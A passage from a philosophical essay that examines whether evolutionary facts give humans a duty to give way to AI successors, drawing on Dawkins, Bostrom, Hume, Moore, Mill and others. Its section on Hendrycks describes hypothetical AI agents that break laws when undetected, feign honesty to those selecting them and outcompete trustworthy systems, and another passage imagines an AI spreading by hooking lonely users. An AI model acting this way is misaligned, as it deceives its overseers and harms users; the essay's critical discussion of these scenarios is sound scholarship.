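In a 1997 review of *Full House*, Richard Dawkins thought that Gould had measured the wrong thing. He agreed that evolution has no tendency to head for humans, but he defined progress differently, as a lineage becoming cumulatively better equipped for its own way of life. Eyes are an obvious example, because no single mutation could produce a working eye, so selection must have kept one small improvement after another. Arms races drive this process most strongly. Faster cheetahs catch the slow gazelles, and faster gazelles leave the slow cheetahs hungry, so after many generations both are superb runners.

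Dawkins is right that evolution can make progress, and a random walk can't explain an eye. But the progress he describes is a lineage getting better at its particular way of life. Tapeworms lost their guts because their hosts digest food for them, and a loss like that can also leave a lineage better equipped. Since this kind of improvement goes in different directions for different lineages, it doesn't make any one being the next step for all the others.

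An arms race also needn't leave either side better off. If cheetahs and gazelles both become faster, the cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than before. Dawkins himself makes this point about forests, where trees put a great deal of wood into tall trunks because their neighbours are tall. If they all stayed short, each would get about as much sunlight with much less wood.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks evolution has something closer to a destination. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collects cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently. High intelligence appears in apes, dolphins and crows, though the lineages of birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago. He infers that the problems organisms face have few good solutions, and that something like humans was more or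 less bound to evolve.

Convergence is decent evidence that intelligence is not a fluke. But it assumes that the lineages which converged are representative of evolution in general, when most lineages have never faced the problems that make a large brain worth the energy it uses. As far as anyone knows, intelligence capable of building telescopes has evolved only once, so there is no second case to show convergence. Conway Morris's argument is also of little help to successionists, because a tendency to produce beings like us is not evidence of a further being that would take our place.

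Successionists' best material comes from *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The book describes eight events that changed how evolution works, mostly by changing how living things store and pass on information. Self-copying molecules came together in compartments, and separate genes joined into chromosomes. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, which had done the work of both. Simple cells gave rise to the larger cells of plants and animals, sex appeared, and some single-celled organisms evolved into multicellular ones. Some solitary animals formed colonies with castes that don't reproduce, and finally some primate societies became human ones, with language. Successionists might add a ninth event in which minds stop depending on biology, which is more or less Moravec's "genetic takeover".

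The transitions on the list did happen, but they are a weak basis for predicting what comes next. McShea accepts that they happened but objects that no consistent standard of complexity connects them, other than closeness to humans. In an article in *Nature* the same year, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex with time, and no evidence that they generally do.

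The transitions also had little to do with one kind of being giving way to another. The bacteria that became mitochondria still live inside our cells, and free-living bacteria are everywhere. Some of the units involved did give something up. A typical worker ant, for example, leaves no offspring, but selection can favour her behaviour because she helps raise her mother's offspring, which carry many of the same genes. Machines would carry none of our genes, so this explanation would not apply to humans giving way to them. If AI does turn out to be a ninth transition, the precedents suggest that people would become parts of something larger, but we can't tell from them whether people would like it.

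### Whether intelligence pays

Successionists also tend to assume that evolution rewards intelligence most. David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart disputes this in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a paper he published in August 2026. He proposes judging ways of life by how long they last, since any standard based on technology or culture would favour humans from the start.

By that standard humans have hardly begun. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, horseshoe crabs for over 450 million, about 1,500 times as long, and cyanobacteria for some three billion. Klotz's second argument concerns mass extinctions. The animals that survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammals survived it with fairly small brains, which grew larger only afterwards. His third argument is that intelligence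 is the only way of life that endangers those who have it. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming, but only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons.

Klotz's comparison of humans with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets a single species against a whole group of species, none of which has lasted anything like 450 million years. Mammal species in the fossil record often lasted only about a million years, which makes humans young but hardly a failure. The human lineage is also exactly as old as the horseshoe crab's, because both go back to the same early cells. Klotz does concede another weakness, that the long-lived groups we can point to are the ones that happened not to die out.

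The argument from mass extinctions has a different problem. Nothing alive at the time had general intelligence, so the extinctions can't show whether it helps a species survive. Klotz finds it telling that palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that helped animals survive the asteroid, but researchers can't find that a trait mattered if they leave it out of their study.

Klotz cites more direct evidence from a 2016 study of mammals by Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues. They found that larger-brained species are now at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies, wean their young late and bear few at a time. But their claim is narrower than the one Klotz needs. According to Inside Science, they think the disadvantages of large brains outweigh the benefits because of the threats that humans are now rapidly imposing.

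Further back in time, larger brains seem to have helped mammals survive. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate was changing quickly and human hunters were spreading across the world. They used braincase volume as a proxy for brain size. At a given body size, the living species had brains 53% larger on average, after adjusting for differences between orders such as primates and carnivores. A fuller correction for shared ancestry reduced the gap to 14%. Large bodies made extinction more likely but large brains reduced the risk, which may be why elephants survived and the smaller-brained American mastodon didn't. Many of the small-brained species lived in South America and Australia, where the extinctions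 were worst, so geography may explain part of the difference.

University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a similar result from the researcher Eric Abelson, covering 40 million years. He found that among most carnivore species, such as weasel-sized ones, those with brains twice as large had considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time. For the largest tenth of species, brain size made little difference. Abelson had earlier found, like Gonzalez-Voyer, that living mammals with larger brains are in greater danger of extinction, and he thinks humans have changed which species die out.

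Large brains have thus helped in some environments and hurt in others. None of these studies tests general intelligence, which lets humans build bombs and vaccines. Only humans have it, though other animals also have large brains.

The remaining part of Klotz's argument, and the most interesting, is about the dangers a species creates for itself. It's doubtful that only intelligent species do this. Klotz counts it as an achievement that cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen. But oxygen was poisonous to much of the life of the time, and some geologists think its rise set off an ice age that covered most of the planet. The cyanobacteria survived, but they had put themselves at risk without being intelligent.

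Klotz also admits that an intelligent species might prevent disasters that would wipe out any other species, and he calls this the most compelling objection to his view. He replies that no species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and that humans have so far created dangers faster than remedies. NASA made some progress on remedies in 2022, when it changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

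Klotz's more modest conclusion, that 300,000 years is too short to show that general intelligence lasts, seems correct. His suggestion that general intelligence may do more harm than good to a species' survival depends mainly on how likely humans are to destroy themselves, and we can learn little about that from the history of horseshoe crabs. Either way, length of survival does not measure worth, as Klotz recognises. If it did, our ancestors should have given way to cyanobacteria, which had already survived far longer.

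### Selection can leave everyone worse off

If evolution did reliably produce more intelligent beings, the results of selection still might not be good, even for the organisms it favours. Dawkins's example of the trees suggests this, and a game that Maynard Smith developed with George Price shows exactly why.

Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of fitness. A "hawk" fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its fitness by 4. A "dove" makes threats but runs away if the other animal attacks. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the prize and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the prize, so each gains 1 on average. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so each loses 1 on average.

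| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| A dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If every animal is a dove, each gets 1. The first hawk meets only doves and gets 2, so hawks multiply, but as they spread they meet one another more often. When a share *p* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 3*p* and a dove 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one half. Hawks do better below that share and doves do better above it, so the population settles at half of each. Everyone then averages 0.5, half of what each got when all were doves. The mean payoff for the population is 1 − 2*p*², so it falls as hawks spread.

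The payoffs measure fitness, not happiness. But even though selection acts only on fitness, it leaves the population with a lower average payoff. That is enough to refute the idea that selection must improve things on average. Something similar happens in Kokko's laboratory bacteria, which outcompete their ancestor but yield fewer cells. In some mathematical models, selection for competitive traits even drives the population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide.

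The result depends on the assumption that animals meet at random. Suppose instead that each animal meets its own type a fraction *r* of the time and meets others at random otherwise. A rare hawk among doves then averages 2 − 3*r*, while the doves still get 1, so hawks can't spread if *r* is more than a third. Animals that live among relatives often meet in this non-random way, and they can evolve to be much more peaceful. Selection can therefore produce cooperation or conflict, depending on who meets whom and how harmful fighting is, so the fact that a trait spread doesn't show that it is good for the population.

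### Bostrom's unhappy futures

Nick Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to our descendants in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He argues against the "Panglossian" view (after Voltaire's optimist, Pangloss) that because evolution has led from bacteria to beings with rich inner lives, it will go on producing more of what we value if we leave it alone. Bostrom describes two futures in which technology and complexity keep advancing while everything we value disappears.

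In the first future, human minds run on computers and can be copied and edited. People start handing over some of their mental work to specialised programs that do it better. Those who hand over more outcompete the others, until only a network of very efficient modules remains. The network may do brilliant science, but it might contain no one who is conscious.

In the second future, minds remain conscious but stop enjoying themselves. Humans joke, dance, play games and fall in love, probably because people who did these things in the past had more descendants. In a different economy, a mind that does nothing but work might do better. Bostrom considers whether showing off could preserve these pastimes, as it preserves the peacock's tail, since a person who has time to spare for music must be doing well. He isn't reassured, because digital minds might find less wasteful ways to prove their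 quality, such as letting others inspect them.

Minds that only work would eventually overtake minds that enjoy life, even if their resources grew only slightly faster. If the minds that enjoy life start with 99% of all resources and increase them by 1% a year, while the others start with 1% and increase them by 2%, the two groups will be level after about 470 years. Bostrom concludes that only coordination could prevent this, and perhaps only a "singleton", a single authority that can set the terms of competition for everyone. A singleton could be a democratic world government, though he recognises that it would have dangers of its own.

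These scenarios assume that competition stays fierce and unregulated for a long time, that minds become easy to redesign, and that the best performance doesn't require consciousness or enjoyment. The last assumption matters most, because if any mind flexible enough to do first-rate work has to be conscious, competition would preserve consciousness. Nobody knows whether that's so, and even if it is, activities like dancing could still disappear. However, Bostrom only has to show that such futures are possible, since he is arguing against the Panglossian view that they won't happen. Successionists who are horrified by the unconscious network need, like Faggella, a standard of value that doesn't come from evolution.

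### Hendrycks on selfish machines

Bostrom's scenarios are about the distant future, while Hendrycks worries about how competition will shape the AI agents that companies are already building. One firm might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also cheat when cheating is safe and profitable, which gives it an advantage even if it rarely does so. Less successful firms then copy the design that did better. AI generations could also be so short that millions pass within a human lifetime. Even if some developers build altruistic agents, Hendrycks expects selfish ones to outcompete them.

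One of his section headings reads "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species". On his account, anyone who considers the winning machines an advance because they won has confused evolution with progress. The machines would be better at spreading, partly because they lie when it benefits them. Page expected free digital minds to turn out well, so he presumably would not want these.

Hendrycks assumes that many different AIs will compete under weak rules, and that deceitful and ambitious AIs will outcompete reliable ones. The second assumption may be wrong, because people want to buy AI systems they can trust, and their choices could favor trustworthy AIs much as breeders' choices made dogs friendlier than wolves. Hendrycks could reply that a clever agent, unlike a dog, might study the people selecting it and learn to seem honest, and he doubts that any training objective can select against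 every form of deception. He proposes institutions that would change the rules of the contest so that cooperative AIs do well, as doves do in the hawk-dove game when they mostly meet other doves.

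## Whether facts about evolution can ground a duty

Suppose the facts supported successionists better than they do, so that evolution reliably produced more capable beings, the winners were happier than the losers, and machines were plainly next. A defender of premise (3) would still have to derive a duty from these facts, and philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about whether that is possible. The best-known objections prove less than people who quote them tend to think, but they show what the defender has to supply.

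### Hume's complaint

The doubt goes back to a paragraph in the 1740 volume of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume had noticed that moral writers begin with what is the case, perhaps about the existence of God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to what people ought to do. Hardly anyone notices the switch, but Hume thinks it matters a great deal, because "ought" expresses a new relation, and a writer who introduces one should explain how it can follow from others that are "entirely different from it". Sutton makes this kind of switch when he moves from describing AI as the inevitable next stage to advising people to embrace it.

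Hume asks for an explanation of how an "ought" can be deduced from an "is" and says that the deduction "seems altogether inconceivable", but he does not prove it impossible. Scholars still disagree about whether he thought it was. Later philosophers turned his remark into the stricter principle that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises, which they call the is–ought gap.

A few pages earlier, Hume gives an example that could also apply to succession. An oak drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that eventually overtops the parent tree and kills it. A child who murders a parent stands in the same relations to the victim, since the parent caused the child's existence and the child caused the parent's destruction. People condemn the child but not the sapling, so Hume concludes that the wrongness can't lie in those relations.

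Hume argues that the wrongness of killing a parent can't lie in the relations between parent and child, because a sapling that outgrows and kills its parent oak stands in the same relations to it. The obvious objection is that the child chose to kill. Hume answers that the choice causes the relations but doesn't change them, which seems too quick. The child knows that the parent wants to live, while the sapling knows nothing, so the wrongness could still lie in facts that the two cases don't share. But the example does count against the cruder idea that growing out of something and then replacing it matters morally in itself. Moravec calls machines our "mind children", but the sapling was also the oak's child, and nobody thinks the oak had a duty to die for it. If humans have such a duty, it must come from something that is absent in the case of the trees.

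Hume thought that wrongness lies in people's responses. He says that someone who examines a murder from every side will find only motives, passions, decisions and thoughts, until they look into themselves and find disapproval. On this view, someone who is horrified by the replacement of humanity and someone who is delighted by it could agree on every fact about evolution. People can accept the gap between facts and duties without accepting Hume's theory of morals. G. E. Moore thought that goodness was objective, but he denied that anyone could find it by studying nature.

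### Spencer's "more evolved" conduct

One way to close the gap between evolutionary facts and moral claims is to define "good" as "more evolved". Showing that something is more evolved would then show that it is good, with no further premise. Philosophers usually attribute this idea to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian writer who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest".

In *The Principles of Ethics*, Spencer treats conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends, and thinks that it evolves. Animals get better at keeping themselves alive and rearing their young, and social animals learn to do both without hindering each other. He then argues that people always use "good" to mean well adapted to some end. A good knife cuts, a bad umbrella lets the rain in, and a good mother meets her children's needs. More evolved conduct is better adapted to preserving oneself, one's offspring and one's fellows,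 so he concludes that what we call good conduct is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

Being well adapted to an end is worth only as much as the end. Spencer himself says that things like knives have no merits apart from human wants, so a knife is good only given what somebody wants to do with it. A poison that kills quickly and leaves no trace is a good poison in the same sense.

Spencer anticipates this objection. He admits that his argument assumes that life is worth living, and says the ultimate question is "Has evolution been a mistake". Pessimists and optimists answer it differently, but he thinks both judge by whether life brings more pleasure than pain. So his ethics ultimately rests on pleasure, and more evolved conduct is good only because it produces a surplus of agreeable feeling.

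He would also be an awkward ally for successionists. He thinks the most evolved conduct exists only in permanently peaceful societies, where creatures pursue their ends without preventing others from pursuing theirs, and also help one another. By that standard, a machine that prospered by pushing humans aside, however clever, would show imperfectly evolved conduct.

### Moore's open question

Moore (1903) argued in *Principia Ethica* that defining "good" as a natural property is a mistake, which he called the "naturalistic fallacy". In the second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, he applied the label to theories that define good by reference to something we can experience, such as pleasure.

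Moore argued that if "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether something more evolved is good would amount to asking whether something good is good, and nobody who understood the words could wonder about that. But people do wonder whether more evolved things are good. That question is open, so the two expressions don't mean the same thing. Moore thought every other definition would fail in the same way, and he concluded that goodness is simple and has no definition.

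Spencer himself supplies the best evidence that "good" does not mean "more evolved". If it did, his question about whether evolution had been a mistake would make no sense. A pessimist who answers "yes" may be wrong, but she hasn't misunderstood the word "good".

Moore was less sure that Spencer had committed the fallacy than later summaries suggest. He complained that the theory of evolution shows only that some kinds of conduct are more evolved than others, and that Spencer seemed to draw an ethical conclusion from this. But he also noticed that Spencer appealed to pleasure. On the reading Moore found most likely, Spencer thinks that pleasure is the only good and that the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. This view doesn't define "good" as "more evolved", but it requires more evolved conduct to be pleasanter on the whole, which Moore thought extremely difficult to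 prove. The guide doesn't look reliable either, since selection can raise fitness while making life worse.

People now use "naturalistic fallacy" for almost any argument that mentions nature and then ethics. Moore objected specifically to definitions of "good", including ones that don't refer to nature, such as "commanded by God". A successionist who argues that more evolved beings are better, as a claim about the world and not a definition, hasn't committed the fallacy, so critics have to answer the argument itself.

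### Huxley's lecture

The biologist T. H. Huxley (Julian's grandfather) had defended Darwin in public for three decades when he rejected evolutionary ethics in a lecture at Oxford, ten years before Moore's book. He was willing to believe that moral feelings had evolved, but pointed out that immoral ones had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. We therefore can't work out which feelings to act on from knowing where they came from.

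He also blamed the phrase "survival of the fittest" for much confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Their survival would not make them better than oaks. He added that if the hemisphere grew hot enough, the Thames valley might support only what flourishes in a tropical jungle.

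Huxley held that society progresses ethically by combating what he called the cosmic process. The struggle for existence rewards those who tread down their competitors, but morality requires people to restrain themselves and help one another, with the aim of "fitting" as many as possible to survive.

One might object that humans, along with their laws and sympathies, are products of evolution and so can hardly fight it. Huxley replied in a note that one part of a system can restrain the rest, as a steam engine's governor limits its speed while being as much a part of the engine as the piston. John Dewey, whose *Evolution and Ethics* (1898) discusses Huxley's lecture, thought this undid much of Huxley's contrast between ethics and evolution. In Dewey's view, people never fight nature as a whole but use one part of it to control another, as gardeners do. And because our surroundings include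 other people and their institutions, the person Huxley considers ethically best may well be the fittest for those surroundings.

Dewey's correction seems right, and it makes Huxley's picture less heroic. It doesn't help the successionist much, since a society that restrained its machines would be no less natural than one that didn't.

"Combat the cosmic process" would also be a poor rule if taken literally. Natural selection produced parents' love for their children, and nobody ought to combat that. But Huxley doesn't derive his duty from evolution. He assumes that people should reduce evil where they can, remarking that nobody professes to doubt it, and uses biology to describe the obstacles they face.

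### Mill's dilemma

In his essay *On Nature*, published posthumously in 1874, Mill asks what people could mean when they say that we should follow nature. He finds that "nature" has two main senses, either everything that happens and all the powers that cause it, or only what happens without deliberate human action.

In the first sense, people cannot help following nature. A man eating dinner and a man swallowing poison both conform to its laws. Someone who falls off a narrow bridge is obeying gravity, but attending to the laws of balance might have helped him cross safely. So it is sensible to tell people to *study* nature, whatever they want to achieve. Telling them to obey it gives them no guidance, because they obey it whether they act well or badly.

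In the second sense, people can disobey nature, and do so whenever they plough a field, wear clothes or put up a lightning rod. All useful action improves on what would have happened anyway, so a rule against interfering would forbid all improvement. The rule would also be immoral, since nature kills everyone, often after long torture, and destroys harvests and homes without regard to who deserves it. Mill says that anyone who imitated nature in this would be the wickedest of men.

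The dilemma applies to succession. Schmidhuber and the effective accelerationists use "evolution" for the development of the whole universe, which is close to Mill's first sense. But then a worldwide ban on AI would also be part of evolution, and so would Butler's war on the machines, if anyone fought it. Whatever humans do about their successors would be the next step in evolution. If "evolution" instead means what happens without human design, AI is not part of it, because engineers designed AI and investors paid for it. A duty not to interfere with that process would forbid people to build successors.

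Successionists will probably say that they mean neither of these, but evolution's overall direction. Mill describes people who argue this way. They accept human control of particular natural events, but treat certain parts of nature as "finger-posts" showing which way things are supposed to go. He says they choose those parts to suit their own preferences. The history of life includes the growth of intelligence in a few lineages, the repeated evolution of parasites, and the extinction of nearly every species that ever lived. Someone who picks out the first as the direction to follow needs to defend the standard they used to pick it.

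He has a similar answer to people who want to help Providence carry out its plans, and that answer also applies to the accelerationists' "will of the universe". If Providence is all-powerful, whatever happens is what it intended, including any resistance. If it is good but not all-powerful, people can discover its intentions only by working out what promotes the general good, which they could have done without mentioning Providence.

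Mill's dilemma works only against people who take nature as their guide. It doesn't apply to someone who says that consciousness is valuable and that machines will have more of it, because she takes consciousness as her guide.

### How far these objections reach

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that the is–ought gap, as people usually state it, doesn't exist. From the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, he inferred that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. In the same way, from "machines will outcompete humans" we can infer "either machines will outcompete humans or humans ought to give way".

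- First argument: *F*. Therefore *F* or *M*.
- Second argument: *F* or *M*. Not *F*. Therefore *M*.

Both arguments are valid, and one of them must reach a moral conclusion from non-moral premises. If "*F* or *M*" counts as a moral statement, the first argument does so, because its only premise is purely factual. If it doesn't, the second does, because neither of its premises is moral but its conclusion is.

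Neither argument would persuade anyone to step aside. The first argument's conclusion is true because machines will outcompete humans, and it would still be true if humans ought to fight to the last. The second argument could persuade only someone who believes "*F* or *M*" but denies *F*, and that person's only reason to believe "*F* or *M*" would already be a reason to believe *M*.

Charles Pigden turned this sort of observation into a reply in 1989. The first argument stays valid if "ought to give way" is replaced with "like marmalade", so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words. The second stays valid only if the same replacement is made in the premise, which shows that the premise already had moral content. This leaves a narrower principle, that no valid argument leads from premises without moral words to a conclusion whose moral words matter to the argument's validity. The narrower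 principle still rules out the step from "successors are next" to "humans ought to give way".

But Pigden also pointed out that the same gap exists outside morality. No substantial conclusion about hedgehogs follows by logic alone from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, yet nobody infers that hedgehogs lie outside the natural world. So moral facts could still be very closely connected to natural facts, even if logic alone can't take us from one to the other.

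William Frankena had raised a related difficulty for Moore in 1939. The title page of *Principia Ethica* quotes the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, "Everything is what it is, and not another thing". If goodness and pleasure are two things, it is a mistake to treat them as the same. But someone who defines goodness as pleasure thinks they are one thing with two names. Accusing her of a fallacy assumes that she is wrong, which is what Moore had to show.

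Moore's defenders can appeal to the open question, but it doesn't prove that defining good as pleasure is wrong, because a correct definition needn't be obvious. A child who can pick out circles may still wonder whether a circle is the set of points at a given distance from a centre. Likewise, people could wonder whether pleasure is good even if the definition were correct.

Later naturalists, Richard Boyd among them, had a better reply, which doesn't depend on definitions. Before modern chemistry, a person could fully understand the word "water" and still wonder whether water was H₂O, although it was. Goodness might likewise be a natural property, even though "good" doesn't mean the same as any description of that property. Moore overlooked this possibility partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes, he didn't distinguish the concept of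 goodness from the property.

This leaves room for evolutionary ethics, but we would have to investigate what goodness is, as chemists did with water. They started with the stuff in rivers and rain and found that its being H₂O explained how it behaved. A naturalist about goodness would have to start with clear cases, such as easing someone's pain or keeping faith with a friend, and find out what they have in common. Fitness is a poor candidate. A nurse who comforts a dying stranger does something good without making anyone more likely to leave descendants. Fitness can also increase without anything good happening, as when a strain of tuberculosis in a hospital becomes resistant to another drug used there. Boyd himself looks to whatever satisfies important human needs, which is a poor starting point for arguing that humans should give way to successors.

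The comparison with water may not hold anyway. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged it in the 1990s with a thought experiment about a distant planet, which can be adapted to machines. Suppose our successors' use of the word "good" is governed by whatever helps them spread. If "good" worked like "water", their word would name a different property from ours, and we wouldn't really be disagreeing when they called it good to remove the last humans and we said it wasn't. Yet we do seem to disagree. Naturalists have replied to this argument, and the dispute continues.

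None of this rules out a bridge premise from facts to duties. "Water is H₂O" is a kind of bridge, since it takes us from "this glass contains water" to "this glass contains H₂O", and chemists supported it with evidence. Robert Richards and Philippa Foot have each tried to defend a moral bridge premise by building a theory of what humans are. Anyone who argues from evolution that humans should give way needs the same sort of defence for their premise, and more evidence that evolution occurred doesn't provide it.

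### Four bridge premises

The simplest candidate premise is that what evolution produces is good. Evolution produced the smallpox virus, which by common estimates killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccinators wiped it out in the 1970s. Even if the virus was good because evolution produced it, the harm it did was reason enough to eradicate it, and we can judge successors by the harm they do as well. It would not help to say that evolution's products are usually good, since the question is about one particular product. Humans and their strong wish to carry on are also products of evolution, so the premise supports humans as much as their successors.

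A more careful successionist might hold that more evolved beings are worth more. "More evolved" is hard to define, since every living lineage is equally old, bacteria have gone through far more generations than we have, and by McShea's measure a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. Most people who use the phrase probably mean something like "more intelligent" or "more sensitive".

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact copy of a person. If such a copy and an ordinary woman with the same body and feelings were both drowning, it would be absurd to save the ordinary woman on the grounds that she has billions of years of evolution behind her and the copy has none. A few philosophers think that the copy would have no thoughts, since they believe that thoughts get their meaning from a history of natural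 selection, but letting her drown for that reason would take a lot of confidence in the theory. If intelligence or feeling gives a being its worth, we can look for those in a machine directly, and its position in an evolutionary sequence adds nothing.

The third candidate is that the fitter deserve to prevail, much as we think the fastest runner deserves the medal and the best applicant deserves the job. It fails because fitness depends on the environment in a way that desert doesn't. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have strong protection against severe malaria, so where malaria kills many children, they are fitter than neighbours without the gene. That doesn't mean they deserve to outlast those neighbours. Getting rid of the mosquitoes would end their advantage without changing what anyone deserves.

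The comparison with races and jobs fails too. Runners choose to compete for a prize for speed, and an employer has work that needs doing. Nobody chose to enter natural selection, and the only prize is the survival that the fitter were likely to get anyway. An AI system could spread faster than its rivals by getting lonely people hooked on it, which would make it fitter without giving it a claim to anything. A successionist might reply that running the world is a job and should go to whoever would do it best. That argument is more serious, but it depends on what counts as running the world well and for whom, and the best candidate might be one that evolution would never have favoured.

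Minsky's remark about not letting evolution's work go to waste suggests a fourth premise, that we owe it to the process that made us to continue it. Many people feel that they owe something to those who came before them, and they keep up farms, languages and religions partly for that reason. But a woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp owes her existence to the war that drove them there, since she would not have been born without it, and she has no duty to keep the war going. She may owe her grandparents a good deal because they loved her and made sacrifices for her, which neither a war nor natural selection can do.

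Saying that we owe the debt to our ancestors instead doesn't help, since most of them, like Minsky's octopus, were working only for their own lives and young. It also isn't clear that building successors would continue evolution, since Minsky himself expected designers to replace natural selection with explicit plans. People who raise children continue evolution without trying to, so a duty to keep it going would count against at least one form of giving way, no longer having children.

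## What theories that ground duties in evolution would require

Even a sound argument that evolution gives us duties might not establish a duty to give way. Several writers have tried to derive duties from evolution, and the duties they arrive at are quite different. Ruse (1986) describes how people turned from the Bible to evolution for moral guidance after *On the Origin of Species*. According to Ruse, the traditional doctrine was that we should help evolution along and not hinder it. Successionists need something like that doctrine, and the biologist Julian Huxley offers the version most favorable to them.

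### Julian Huxley and the business of evolution

In 1943, fifty years after T. H. Huxley attacked evolutionary ethics at Oxford, his grandson Julian defended it in the same lecture series. *Touchstone for ethics, 1893-1943* (Huxley and Huxley, 1947) collects both lectures. Like Dewey, Julian thought that people are part of the cosmic process and can steer it without having to fight it.

Julian Huxley thought that only humans could continue evolutionary progress. In 1942 he argued that evolution makes progress when a lineage gains more control over its surroundings, and that nearly every other lineage had become too specialised to progress further. His *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957) compares humanity to a man who suddenly finds himself managing director of "the biggest business of all", evolution. The man wasn't asked whether he wanted the job, and he can't refuse it, because what humans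 do will determine where evolution goes next, whether or not they notice.

Huxley describes this job in two ways that have different consequences for successors. In one, humans are agents for the rest of the world who should realize its potentialities as fully as possible. Suppose machines could understand and enjoy far more than any human, but needed the room that humans take up. Humans who kept them out would then be like a trustee who spent the trust's money on himself. Huxley also gave humans the job because no other creature could do it, so a more capable being would seem to have a better claim to it. I know of no evolutionary theory that comes closer to implying an obligation to give way.

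The other description is much less useful to successionists. Huxley writes that the job "really boils down to" the fullest realization of *man's* possibilities. He calls a well-developed, well-integrated personality the highest product of evolution. He thinks people have a duty to realize and enjoy their own possibilities, and another to serve their community, the generations to come and the advancement of the species. He names this belief "transhumanism" and explains it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He expects a life as different from ours as ours is from Peking Man's, so he isn't attached to humans as they are. But those who live it are our descendants, and the essay doesn't mention thinking machines.

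Huxley probably saw no conflict between the two descriptions, because he thought the world's possibilities depended on human ones. Machines could separate them. His other views suggest which he would have chosen. Elsewhere in the same book, he argues that a state exists to help its members develop, and that this rules out fascism, Stalinism and any other worship of the state. Someone who won't sacrifice people to the state needs a special reason to sacrifice them to the universe. In the 1943 lecture he also made respect for human individuality one of the conditions that further social evolution has to meet. (He was a eugenicist all the same, and later led Britain's Eugenics Society, so his respect for individuals coexisted with strong views about who should have children.)

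The word "possibilities" is also too broad, since a new parasite or a new method of torture realizes a possibility. Huxley wants people to pursue the possibilities that are worth having for their own sake, such as beauty, understanding, enjoyment and a deep inner life. The list is good, but he can't have derived it from evolution, because evolution also produced parasites such as tapeworms. A successionist who adopts the list has to show that machines would enjoy and understand things.

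She also has to show that humans and machines can't both flourish. If machines can flourish in space while humans flourish on Earth, the world realizes more of its possibilities with both than with machines alone. So Huxley's theory supports giving way only if we accept the first description of the job, drop his respect for individuals, and assume that humans would keep machines from flourishing.

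### Richards and the evolved altruist

In *Justification Through Biological Faith* (1986), Robert J. Richards, a historian of science at the University of Chicago, defends an evolutionary ethics that doesn't depend on progress. He was answering critics of an essay he had published the same year. Richards assumes, without trying to prove it, that selection among relatives and among groups gave humans an urge to care about their community's welfare, to help people in distress at some sacrifice to themselves, and to approve of others who do so. He argues that if this is true, people can validly draw moral conclusions from facts.

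One of Richards's arguments compares morality to logic. People evolved to reason by rules such as modus ponens, inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Richards thinks they also evolved to infer "I ought to do it" from "this act would help the community". On this view, someone who sees a child drowning can infer directly that they ought to help.

Another argument, meant for people who doubt that moral rule, relies on a more general rule that from "*y* is fundamentally *x*" we may conclude "*y* ought to act in *x*-fashion". By this rule, humans ought to act altruistically because selection made them fundamentally altruistic.

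The philosopher Alan Gewirth objected that selection gave people murderous impulses as well as altruistic ones. Richards replies that altruism and aggression come from different motives, which different selection pressures produced. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why humans are fundamentally altruistic rather than aggressive. If we counted aggression as fundamental, the same rule would imply that we ought to be aggressive. The "ought" in the rule may also express only a prediction, as in "the train ought to be here by now."

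William Hughes objected to the comparison with logic, arguing that all rational people accept its basic rules but don't all accept the same basic moral principles. Richards answers that if his natural history is right, moral people will accept the principle of altruism, because that is how they are made. He adds that people don't always accept logic either. In a 1983 study of scientists with no formal training in logic, 11% failed to recognize modus ponens as valid, and almost 60% failed to recognize modus tollens, which goes from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A".

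These figures weaken Hughes's contrast, but they also weaken Richards's case. If most untrained scientists don't recognize modus tollens, it would be hard to defend the rule by saying that people evolved to accept it. Logicians instead show that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Richards has no comparable test for the rule of altruism.

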